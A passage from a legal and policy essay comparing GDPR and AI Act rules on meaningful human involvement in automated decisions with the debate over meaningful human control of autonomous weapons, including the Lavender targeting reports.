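Another large difference is whether a mistake can be corrected afterwards. Article 22 relies on correction, since a bank covered by one of its exceptions may refuse an applicant first and reconsider later. Someone killed by a weapon cannot contest the decision, so the weapons debate has a strong reason to concentrate on what people do beforehand and on ways to stop a weapon already on its way, such as the deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms in the draft. The contrast is not complete, because an army can rebuild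 a bridge it should not have bombed, and somebody who loses medical cover through an automated decision may die before a human reconsiders it.

Some people would reject a weapon that selects human targets, however much general control people had over it. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC law blog, 3 December 2026) argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The ICRC also wanted other autonomous weapons limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house becomes a military target only through its use, and it may be a civilian home again by the time the weapon strikes. Article 22's special rules for sensitive data are faintly similar in that they tighten the conditions where a mistake would be worst, though explicit consent can still make full automation lawful.

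### Agreement about the token human

The two debates agree that having a person present in name only is not enough. In the September talks, Bangladesh warned that references to "direct" and "indirect" control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and asked for human judgement to remain meaningful in the circumstances in which force is used. A data-protection authority could raise the same concern about a clerk who reviews automated decisions in name only. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control, and Britain's ICO asks for something similar from people who work with automated decisions.

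They also propose similar remedies. Under the 2025 draft on weapons, states should provide understandable interfaces and training, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. Most of these measures appear unchanged in guidance for banks, and the rest could too. The two groups may have reached these remedies independently, because anyone who studies how people work with machines soon comes across hurried operators and confusing screens. The similarity means that the doubts about reviewers also apply to weapons. A trained operator with a clear screen and real power to refuse may still accept a mistaken target, much as the doctors in Pakistan accepted mistaken advice.

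People in both fields disagree about how firm such requirements should be. Bangladesh objected that phrases like "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional. Canada thought the measures should depend on context and did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary but pointed out that they set no maximum area or time for a weapon's operation. The Working Party's guidelines leave the same kind of gap because they use "should" and set no minimum time.

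### A test of scope and a limit on force

Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement first determines whether Article 22 applies to a decision. A decision made without it may still be lawful if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

Supporters of meaningful human control use the phrase to separate acceptable from unacceptable force. Contract and consent have no counterpart here, since nobody agrees to be a target. Adding a qualified person frees a bank from one set of duties, but it helps an army meet duties that it has anyway under the law of war. An army must spare civilians whether it uses a drone that searches for its own targets or a soldier with a rifle.

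Diplomats also need a test of scope, but they word it differently. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). That clause has the same function as "solely" in Article 22. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the description the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it.

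Under both tests, a system can be automated even if people set its rules in advance. Under the 2025 draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous if an operator had set its target parameters, just as a speeding fine is still automated although somebody chose the speed limit. Before the group adopted its September report, the chair explained that personnel might pick out a particular enemy formation themselves. But a weapon that itself selects targets from a whole category, such as tanks, still fits the draft's description.

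The two tests treat human approval differently. The chair recorded that a system's capabilities are what matter, so a weapon that can attack alone counts as autonomous even when someone approves every shot. Article 22 depends on how the decision was actually made, so a bank's program can fall under the rule one day and outside it the next, when a competent analyst reads the files.

But a weapon that cannot fire until somebody presses a button seems to fall outside the September description, which does not require that person to understand anything before pressing it. The law of war would still apply to the weapon, but the report's own provisions on control and human judgment apparently would not. Roff and Moyes refused to regard such a person as being in control, yet that person's involvement could take a weapon out of the new rules. The Working Party closed the equivalent gap in data protection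 by refusing to count a token gesture as human involvement.

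## Where the two vocabularies meet in AI policy and law

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, describes the software in autonomous weapons as "not very different" from software in civilian use. Since then, several European institutions have covered autonomous weapons and automated decisions about people in a single text. These texts are the best place to look for a merger of the two standards, because the institutions had to choose wording for both at once.

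### Four tests of convergence

The two fields can resemble each other in several ways, and some are better evidence of a merger than others. Four questions help to separate them:

- **Shared words.** Do people in both fields use the same phrase, including the noun? The adjective alone shows little, since people also speak of meaningful work and meaningful conversations.
- **Citation.** Does a text in one field rely on a text from the other when it describes what the human has to do?
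- **Shared content.** Must the human know and do the same things in both fields?
- **Shared legal effect.** Does the same legal consequence follow in both fields if the human does too little?

Two drafters can choose the same word by chance, and they can arrive at similar content independently, as happened with many of the remedies for hurried operators. A citation proves that one drafter knew of the other's work, but not that they agreed with it. The fourth test is the hardest to pass, and passing it is the only result that would directly change anyone's rights.

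The Working Party's guidelines, finalised in February 2018, do badly on these tests. They attach "meaningful" to nouns other than "control", their source list includes nothing on weapons, and Article 22 has no equivalent in the law of war. The main overlap in content with the weapons standard is that token human involvement satisfies neither.

### The ethics texts of 2018 and 2019

The ethics group, an independent body that advises the European Commission, adopted its statement on 9 March 2018. It saw a broad consensus in debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars that "Meaningful Human Control" is essential for moral responsibility. It added that the principle was first suggested for weapons, and credited the group Article 36 in a footnote. Its rapporteur, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had recently co-written an account of meaningful human control that covered cars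 as well as weapons.

Another sentence in the statement is much closer to data protection. The group argued that human dignity implies that "meaningful human intervention and participation" must be possible in matters that concern people, so nobody should manage and decide about humans as if they were objects or data. Bygrave had found a similar concern for dignity behind the old rule on automated decisions. But the ethics group cited neither Article 22 nor the Working Party here, and it credited the weapons campaigners only with the "control" wording.

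The statement never explains whether meaningful intervention and meaningful control are the same thing. It also mentions a possible "right to meaningful human contact", so it applies "meaningful" to four different nouns in 20 pages. The adjective looks more like a fashionable word than a defined standard.

In March 2018 the Commission announced that its planned ethics guidelines would build on the statement, according to the text republished by Wired-Gov. This could have brought the weapons phrase into the EU's general rules for AI, but the expert group that wrote the guidelines used a different term, "human agency and oversight", for its first requirement, as SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reported. The group discussed autonomous weapons separately, among its areas of concern.

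PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection in research and technology, connects this requirement to the GDPR's rights to human intervention and against solely automated decisions. So in 2019 human oversight of civilian systems was clearly linked to data protection, while "meaningful human control" was still a term for weapons.

### Parliament's resolution of January 2021

The European Parliament used the weapons phrase more freely. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) reports that in September 2018 the Parliament called for a common European position that would ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems". 82% of voting members supported the resolution.

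Two years later, the European Parliament (2020) proposed its own regulation on the ethics of AI in general. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the proposal called for human oversight to be meaningful, whether it took the form of review, judgment, intervention or control. It therefore applied "meaningful" to terms from both the GDPR and weapons debates.

On 20 January 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on civil and military AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. It covers autonomous weapons, decisions by public authorities, health, justice and transport. The Legal Affairs Committee had prepared the text, and its French version, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), shows how the wording changes with the subject:

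| Subject | Phrase in the French report | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil AI in general | "véritable contrôle humain" | Someone can correct, halt or disable the system at any time |
| Autonomous weapons | "véritable contrôle humain" | Humans select targets and decide on lethal action |
| Weapons excluded from EU defence funding | "contrôle humain significatif" | Human control over selecting and engaging targets must be possible |
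| Decisions by public authorities | "surveillance humaine véritable" | Not defined, but listed with transparency and a way to contest the decision |
| Solely automated decisions under the GDPR | No such phrase | Prohibited unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards |

"Véritable" means real or genuine. The European Parliament's English summary, *Artificial intelligence*, uses "meaningful human control" in the general passage. The resolution passes the test of shared words there, since it applies the phrase used for weapons to a bank's software as well as an army's. The passage on public authorities keeps "véritable" but replaces control with "surveillance", the French for oversight or supervision.

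The general passage seems to have started as a rule about weapons. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's documents, records a committee amendment of September 2020 requiring "all military uses of AI" to be subject to meaningful human control. By January 2021 the passage covered civil uses too. This is the clearest case of European politicians extending the phrase from one field to the other, although the drafts do not include their reasons.

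The passage's requirement is less suited to decisions about people. Suppose a housing office uses a program to decide on benefits, and an official can switch it off if it malfunctions, as Parliament wanted. If the official never looked at the file of an applicant the program turned down, the Working Party would still consider the refusal solely automated.

Parliament dealt with the applicant's position in other passages. The committee wanted authorities to tell people when a decision rests on information from an AI system, and wanted people to be able to contest the decision and have their challenge resolved without AI. The passages on weapons contain no equivalent protections. Under those passages, operators should instead fully understand the situation, notice when it changes and be able to stop an attack.

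One concern of data-protection lawyers also appears in the military part of the report. The committee warned of the obvious risks when a person bases a decision exclusively on data, profiles and recommendations generated by machines. The warning applies both to an analyst who sees only a score and to an officer who sees only a proposed target. Among other remedies, the committee proposed independent audits of high-risk systems used by either public or military authorities.

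The committee handled the GDPR less carefully. Its report described the GDPR as prohibiting solely automated decisions with "adverse" legal effects unless EU or national law authorises them. This description is close to the rule in the separate directive on police data and omits Article 22's exceptions for contract and consent. The report did not mention the Working Party's test at this point, or connect "real" oversight of public decisions with the meaning of "solely".

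The resolution partly passes the test of citation. The committee listed the GDPR, the expert group's guidelines and Parliament's 2018 resolution on weapons among the texts it had considered, but it did not use either field's texts to explain the other's standard. It also used the weapons vocabulary inconsistently. One passage defines lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, while a later one would allow such weapons if they are under strict human control. By the earlier definition, a weapon under strict human control would not be a lethal autonomous weapon.

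According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the press text on the vote used even looser wording. Its opening sentence asked only that AI be subject to "human control", although the text kept "meaningful" for lethal decisions. The writer therefore probably did not think of "meaningful human control" as a technical term for all AI.

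The resolution was not binding, but it welcomed an agreement between Parliament and the member states that became law later in 2021 as part of the rules of the European Defence Fund. Under these rules, the EU does not fund the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets. Meaningful human involvement has a different legal consequence under the GDPR, where a bank that automates decisions without it needs an exception under Article 22.

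### Where the AI Act's oversight rule came from

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include programs for credit scoring and recruitment. Lazcoz and de Hert follow the rule back to a White Paper that the Commission published in February 2020. It gave four examples of oversight:

1. Only a human may reject an application for social-security benefits.
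2. A program may reject an application for a credit card, but a human must be able to review the refusal afterwards.
3. A person can press a stop button when a driverless car is not operating safely.
4. The car's designers make it stop in certain conditions, such as poor visibility.

Lazcoz and de Hert match the first two examples with the two human roles in Article 22. The car examples concern the safety of machines. So the rule on oversight comes partly from data protection and partly from engineering, and neither has an obvious link to weapons. Lazcoz and de Hert report no military source, but they were not looking for one, so this is weak evidence that none exists. However, Parliament's committee noted in its report that the White Paper did not take military uses into account, which makes an unreported military source less likely.

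In *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu argued that human oversight appeals to lawmakers as a procedural safeguard because it is easy to introduce and to observe. The danger is that oversight ends up protecting nobody's rights while authorities use it to justify automation. Green later criticized oversight policies on similar grounds. Koulu's argument also suggests that lawmakers could have adopted the same safeguard in data protection and AI regulation simply because it was convenient.

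### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly addressed to the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of automation bias
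- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations. The final text requires them to "properly" understand the relevant ones, which is more realistic for a machine-learning model that even its developer can't fully explain.

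Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This closely resembles the Working Party's demand for authority and competence. The bank would have to train its analyst to understand the score, and the developer would have to give the analyst a way to override it.

But Article 14 is about what people are able to do. The senior credit officer who always defers to the score has every ability Article 14 lists, so the developer may have complied with it in full. The officer's refusals are still solely automated under the Working Party's test. A bank therefore can't prove that its decisions fall outside Article 22 by showing that it bought a system people can override.

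If an experienced lender properly considers each application, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to a high-risk scoring program, but Article 14 of the AI Act still does. Some programs that make decisions under Article 22 are not high-risk systems under the AI Act.

Lazcoz and de Hert think the GDPR and the AI Act fit together well, because the AI Act regulates the design of systems, which Article 22 of the GDPR largely doesn't address. The developer's instructions can also help a bank write the impact assessment in which it describes its reviewers' role. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the EU's data-protection authorities saw human oversight in the AI Act as key to respecting the right in Article 22. However, Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws address human oversight to some extent, but neither does enough about its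 quality or about how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

### "Effectively" in place of "meaningful"

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after Parliament had demanded meaningful human control of military and civil AI. In Article 14, on human oversight, the Commission used the word "effectively" instead, and it remained there through three years of negotiations. The final Act, like the GDPR, uses "meaningful" to describe information. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

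The weapons campaigners considered the term "effective" in 2016 and rejected it as too focused on outcomes. That focus makes more sense in a law about product design, because a developer can test whether people using a particular screen notice errors. It is harder to test whether human involvement in a lender's decision was meaningful.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses both words in its 2025 paper on oversight. A heading refers to "effective and meaningful human oversight", and the paper defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", in contrast to a procedural formality (EDPS, 2025). The requirement of active involvement could come from Bygrave, but the requirement that it improve the decisions is new and very demanding. Most of the Swedish caseworkers would not meet it, at least if quality means directing help to those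 who need it most.

### The double check for biometric identification

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance by physical traits, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could matter a great deal.

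This is the only place where Article 14 requires human involvement in a particular result. The check comes before anyone acts on the result, as the Working Party required for human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also resembles approving a target that a weapon has proposed, because the reviewer must decide whether the machine has identified the right person or object.

A second person does not guarantee a real review, however. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree did not convince the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, and two people who both trust the software may confirm the same mistake. Article 14's requirement that they verify the match separately is meant to prevent this, but a court would still need records of what each person looked at.

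Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 is too new to have produced case law comparable to that on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Civilian rules in the campaign against autonomous weapons

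Most of the possible influence discussed so far runs from weapons to civilian AI. Since 2022, campaigners have also brought civilian rules into the weapons debate.

Automated Decision Research, part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions: shared challenges in the civil and military spheres* in 2022. Less than a year earlier, in December 2021, states had failed to agree on negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners had good reason to look for help elsewhere, since many governments that were unwilling to regulate these weapons were regulating civilian AI.

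In April 2025 Human Rights Watch published *A Hazard to Human Rights*, on autonomous weapons and "digital decision-making". The report assesses these weapons under human-rights law, including the right to privacy, and considers their use in policing as well as war. This brings the weapons debate closer to data protection, because human-rights law also applies to how governments treat people in peacetime.

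Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a briefing written in March for the talks in Geneva, argues that personal data are at the core of autonomous weapons. Armies use such data to train and test the software and to identify people, and some of the data come from social media and other civilian sources. Privacy International wants states to limit which data may go into a weapon, to stop civilian data from being reused for targeting without clear, lawful safeguards, and to show that any processing is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

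These demands are familiar from privacy law, but the briefing never mentions Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, or the Working Party's standard of meaningful human involvement. Privacy International had commented on that standard in 2017. The briefing repeats a concern from those comments, that people trust machines too much to check them properly, but now supports it with a study of weapons by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Privacy International was therefore as well placed as any organisation to treat meaningful human involvement and meaningful human control as one standard.

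The omission may have a practical reason, since Article 22 mostly helps people who can ask for something, such as a reconsideration, and the target of a weapon can't. The briefing also argues that human supervision cannot make up for a weapon's many faults. It criticises the focus on the one person who will "hit the button" and calls for assessing control across the weapon's whole life, from its design and data to the chain of command. This approach is closer to the AI Act's duties for developers than to the GDPR's emphasis on who considered a particular file.

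### Why the laws cannot apply to the same weapon

A more basic obstacle, raised in the briefing's footnotes, is that the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The GDPR likewise excludes member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Privacy International finds a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and describes the result as a regulatory vacuum in which armies process large amounts of personal data without an adequate legal framework.

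These exclusions settle the fourth test for armed forces. Even if every document used identical wording, a soldier who carelessly approved a target would not breach Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 14 of the AI Act. The law of war would apply instead.

Policing is the most likely exception. Privacy International warns that technology developed for war tends to move into police work and border control. If the police used a military system to pick out suspects, the AI Act could apply, because the exclusion depends on what a system is used for. The EU's directive on police data could also apply. Anyone who also thought police weapons need meaningful human control would then have to consider both standards in a single case.

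European institutions have not worked out what would follow. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) covers only armed conflict. The rapporteur, the Swiss politician Damien Cottier, thought that police use deserved its own report, but that the issue did not seem to arise in member states at the time.

### Four explanations for the resemblance

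Data-protection authorities may have borrowed "meaningful" from the weapons debate. The ethics group's statement gives this some support, since it shows that the phrase "meaningful human control" was circulating among European advisers on technology by March 2018. But the Working Party had already used "meaningful" in October 2017, and the ethics group gave no weapons source for "meaningful human intervention", although it had one for "control". Campaigners were using "meaningful human control" in 2013, which rules out borrowing of that phrase in the other direction.

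The standards may also have begun separately and merged later, but the merger seems to have been largely confined to Parliament, and it was incomplete even there. The best evidence for a merger is Parliament's general passage of January 2021, particularly because it grew out of a passage about military AI. A lasting merger should also be visible in later documents, but the Commission chose another word for the AI Act and left weapons out of it. The privacy authorities that met in Seoul in 2025 cited no weapons text in their resolution on human oversight, and Privacy International kept the two subjects apart in 2026.

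Parallel use fits the pattern of citations better. Courts and authorities in data protection mostly cite the GDPR, the Working Party and each other, while diplomats argue about humanitarian law and earlier drafts from Geneva. But parallel use does not explain why both fields settled on the same adjective and recommend such similar training, screens and safeguards.

Both debates could have drawn that from earlier research by psychologists and engineers on how people supervise machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task can leave a person with the job of monitoring it, which people do badly. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next the person has a limited time to veto the action. Both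 levels reappear in Sharkey's scale for weapons. The term "automation bias" also comes from this research, and it appears in Article 14, in the draft rules on weapons and in guidance for data-protection reviewers.

The same research popularised the terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop". The two fields evidently took over this vocabulary and developed it separately, since they now use it in different ways. Lazcoz and de Hert use "out of the loop" for the employee who reconsiders an automated refusal on request. In the Parliamentary Assembly's report, a weapon with the human out of the loop is one in which nobody can intervene.

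"Meaningful" may have an even simpler origin, as an ordinary word for ruling out human involvement that is only for show. Translators have treated it as an ordinary word. The French report of 2021 uses "véritable" for weapons in most places and "significatif" in another, which would be odd if either were an established technical term. Spain's data-protection authority, as quoted by Lazcoz and de Hert, requires action that is "significativa y no simbólica" (meaningful and not symbolic).

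This last explanation accounts for most of the evidence, including the similar content and the missing citations. But it would be hard to disprove, because an ordinary word can appear anywhere. It also doesn't exclude a small amount of borrowing.

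## Whether one concept can serve both fields

Courts, regulators and diplomats have mostly kept meaningful human involvement and meaningful human control apart, but several philosophers and lawyers treat them as versions of one problem. The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have worked out the fullest theory of this kind. They began with weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), but wrote that their ideas "apply equally to automated decision-making". If they are right, the same test could apply to a bank's automated decisions and an army's weapons.

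### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, also philosophers, and extended it from one person's mind to a whole system of people, software and machines. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help an injured person in the street, but the phobia keeps them from acting on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and has to answer for the result.

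Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Good results are not enough to show that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Finding out whether a system tracks something therefore requires asking what it would have done if the facts had been different. They took this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

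The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to realise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both parts, so the condition is not met if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

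Neither condition requires an operator at the moment of attack. A commander who prepares properly may keep control of a weapon that then acts alone, although the two philosophers doubted that existing training and procedures were good enough. A system under meaningful control can still be bad. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is clearly culpable.

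### The two conditions applied to a loan

Suppose the bank's lending policy excuses arrears caused by illness, and the applicant's old arrears date from a long hospital stay. If the bank would have refused this applicant whether illness or careless spending had caused the arrears, its system does not track a reason it is supposed to respond to. The system includes the analyst as well as the program, so an analyst who reads the applicant's letter can take the illness into account when the program does not.

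Tracing fails if the people who built the score know it is unreliable for applicants with short credit histories but expect the analysts to catch the mistakes, while the analysts assume the builders have already dealt with the problem. The table compares the results with those of the Working Party's test.

| Arrangement at the bank | Working Party's test | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A sound program decides alone, and its chief designer understands it and answers for the refusals | Solely automated | Possibly under meaningful control |
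| An analyst with authority reads every file and corrects the program | Meaningful involvement | Probably under meaningful control |
| Designers and analysts each rely on the other to catch errors | Depends on what the analysts do with each file | Not under meaningful control |
| Analysts carefully apply a policy of refusing everyone from a poor district | Meaningful involvement | Under the bank's control, even if the policy is unlawful |

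The chief designer's case matters most. Article 22 applies because nobody has looked at any applicant's file, yet the system may satisfy both of the philosophers' conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system as a whole to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that somebody can answer for it. Under the Working Party's reading of "solely", a person must have taken part in the decision about the particular applicant. Tracking and tracing therefore cannot replace that reading, because a bank that relied on them could automate every refusal and still call the decisions human.

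Asking what would have happened if the facts had been different gives a more exact meaning to "actual influence on the result", and a bank could test its analysts on this by planting errors. Tracing also brings in the people who built the score, who can compare its results for different groups of applicants.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. The bank wants to avoid losses, the applicant wants somebody to consider the hospital stay, and the legislature wants no discrimination. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about which reasons are relevant, and disputes over lending are often about this question.

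### The argument for a single concept

Someone who wanted one concept for both fields could argue as follows:

1. In both fields, an organisation can give a person a place in the procedure but no real influence on the result.
2. In both fields, the presence of such a person makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.
3. The same conditions would give that person real influence: enough time, information, training and authority.
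4. If the failure, the harm and the remedy are the same, one concept can cover them.

In both fields, some people are involved in automated processes in name only. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) introduced the term "quasi-automation" for processes that are automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. Its examples are the driver of a self-driving car, the police officer who searches air passengers picked out by an algorithm, and the badly paid worker who checks posts for Facebook. It also cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

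Wagner also quotes the Working Party's sentence about a "token gesture" and cites Roff and Moyes's paper on weapons in the same argument. Scholars have thus made a connection that the official texts on data protection did not, though fairly few scholars are involved. Daniele Amoroso, van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio had all written about weapons before they and three others wrote *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues), which extends the concept to AI in general.

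Wagner proposed seven signs of quasi-automation: little time, poor qualifications, heavy personal liability, little support, a person who has to adapt to the system, missing information, and a lack of power to change the result. Most of these would fit easily into a regulator's guidance. Wagner also thought that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency, but a low override rate alone doesn't prove this.

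The claim about responsibility is weaker. Wagner's driver may need 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control of the car, but is still liable for the crash. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a related wrong, "agency laundering", in which people obscure their own moral responsibility by letting a technology take part in their decisions. A bank that blames its software for a refusal might be an example. Under the GDPR, however, the bank remains the controller and is responsible for the decision even if no particular person made it. The law can still fail to assign responsibility when two companies are involved, as nearly happened with SCHUFA and its customers.

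Token human review creates a more serious legal problem in war than at a bank, where it hides who made the decision. A court generally can't convict a person of a war crime without proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. If a machine chose the wrong target and nobody foresaw it, there may be no one to convict.

The claim about remedies holds for some weapons. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a study of weapons, lists three ways in which control becomes nominal: the person doesn't understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about its surroundings. At least the first two can also occur when bank staff review automated decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross held a meeting of experts in June 2018 to learn from civilian autonomous systems, and concluded that civilian experience could inform human control of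 weapons. But more time to review a case, which can help bank staff, doesn't help a commander who launches a drone before it has found a target.

The two fields could need different standards even if the failure and the remedies were identical. Courts apply one concept of negligence to surgeons and lorry drivers but expect quite different things of them.

### From weapons to the courtroom

Meaningful human control has to change a great deal when it is transferred from weapons to courts, as one attempt shows. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) took the three roles they had given to people who control weapons and applied them to judges who use AI. In their view, a judge must catch the program's errors, remain accountable for the outcome, and be the recognisable source of decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property. They support the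 last requirement with Article 22 of the GDPR, quoting the right to contest in paragraph 3.

They also kept the idea that the necessary control depends on the case, but they replaced the scale of weapons with a new one:

- A judge decides with support from a program.
- A program suggests a decision, and a judge approves it or gives reasons for departing from it.
- A program issues a binding decision, and a human checks it only if one of the parties asks.
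- A program issues a decision that is binding and final.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept only the first arrangement or, at most, the second for decisions about personal freedom or family relationships. For routine questions, they would accept the second or third. They consider letting a program make the final decision contrary to meaningful human control in principle, but would allow exceptions for rights that people can give up, if everyone concerned gives informed consent.

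In data protection, this scale would link human attention to the stakes of the decision, which the Working Party's single test does not do. But the second arrangement requires people to give reasons only when they disagree, so it could encourage them to agree, as could the Global Privacy Assembly's advice on documentation.

Under the new scale for courts, a party to a lawsuit can ask for a human check and can consent to automation. The original scale for weapons has no counterpart to these features, since a person about to be hit by a missile can do neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe their project as drawing lessons from weapons for the courts. The lessons did carry over, but the rules had to be rewritten around the rights of the people affected.

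### Why the duties differ

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify who should control what, so it can hide some differences. At the bank, developers choose the program's training data, a manager sets the cut-off, and an analyst may change a single refusal. The applicant also has a kind of control through the right to contest, and the legislature can decide that some matters are unsuitable for scoring. Someone could be satisfied with one of these forms of control and alarmed by the absence of another. Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a definition, and often wrote simply "human control". Because the phrase is so open, it can cover both fields, but it doesn't settle individual cases in either.

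The duties in the two fields protect different people, which is a reason for keeping two concepts but does not by itself require them. Bygrave describes the GDPR's rules as subjecting automated systems to greater "human control", and he bases claims to an explanation on what he calls cognitive sovereignty, a person's interest in understanding their surroundings and themselves. A loan applicant has that interest, while a civilian near a target has a more urgent interest in staying alive. Surgeons and lorry drivers also endanger different people, yet one concept of negligence covers both.

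Another objection to a single concept is that a death is irreversible, unlike a bank's refusal of credit. Supporters can answer that the concept can require stricter control when the stakes are higher, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's scales do. This answer is partly convincing, because data protection already covers decisions with very different stakes.

The right to contest a decision is harder to fit into the philosophers' concept. Under Article 22(3), a person intervenes partly so that the data subject can be heard, which has value even if the decision stays the same. Tracing comes close to covering this, because it requires someone to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to what the system does, but it gives those others no way to express them. A bank could meet both of the philosophers' conditions without having a complaints procedure. If data-protection law adopted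 their concept as its whole standard, the bank would have to reason well about applicants but would no longer have to hear them.

### Two officers with 20 seconds a name

An official in a benefits office receives a list of 900 people whom a program has flagged for possible fraud. The office will stop their housing benefit if the official approves. At 20 seconds a name, which is just long enough to confirm that the name matches an address, the list takes five hours.

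*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, described targeting officers in a similar position. It reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One unnamed source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man.

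According to a repost by the news site IMEMC, up to 37,000 people were marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through that many names in about 206 hours. A 2024 opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer cited +972's figure of a 10% error rate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army disputes this account of the human role, saying that the system's data is advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The army was describing what analysts are required to do, whereas Abraham's source described what some of them did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same kind of difference between Uber's protocols and its employees' conduct, and ruled against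 Uber because the company had not proved its account. These reports mention no court that has required the army to prove its account.

If the source is right, the two officers fail in the same way. Each confirms a detail about a person's identity without examining why the machine listed that person. Neither would pass the Working Party's test. The Economist's *Who is in control?* (2024) summarised +972's reports as describing humans "ostensibly in control" but without real understanding. That description fits the benefits official equally well, which is the best evidence for a shared concept.

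Giving each officer ten minutes per name instead of 20 seconds has different results in the two cases. The benefits official can read the file, notice that the program has mixed up two people with the same surname, and keep the payments going. The targeting officer may also find that a man has no link to an armed group, but still has to know who else will be in the building when the bomb falls, and the file doesn't contain that information. The law of war requires an assessment of expected civilian harm even if the system has identified the man correctly.

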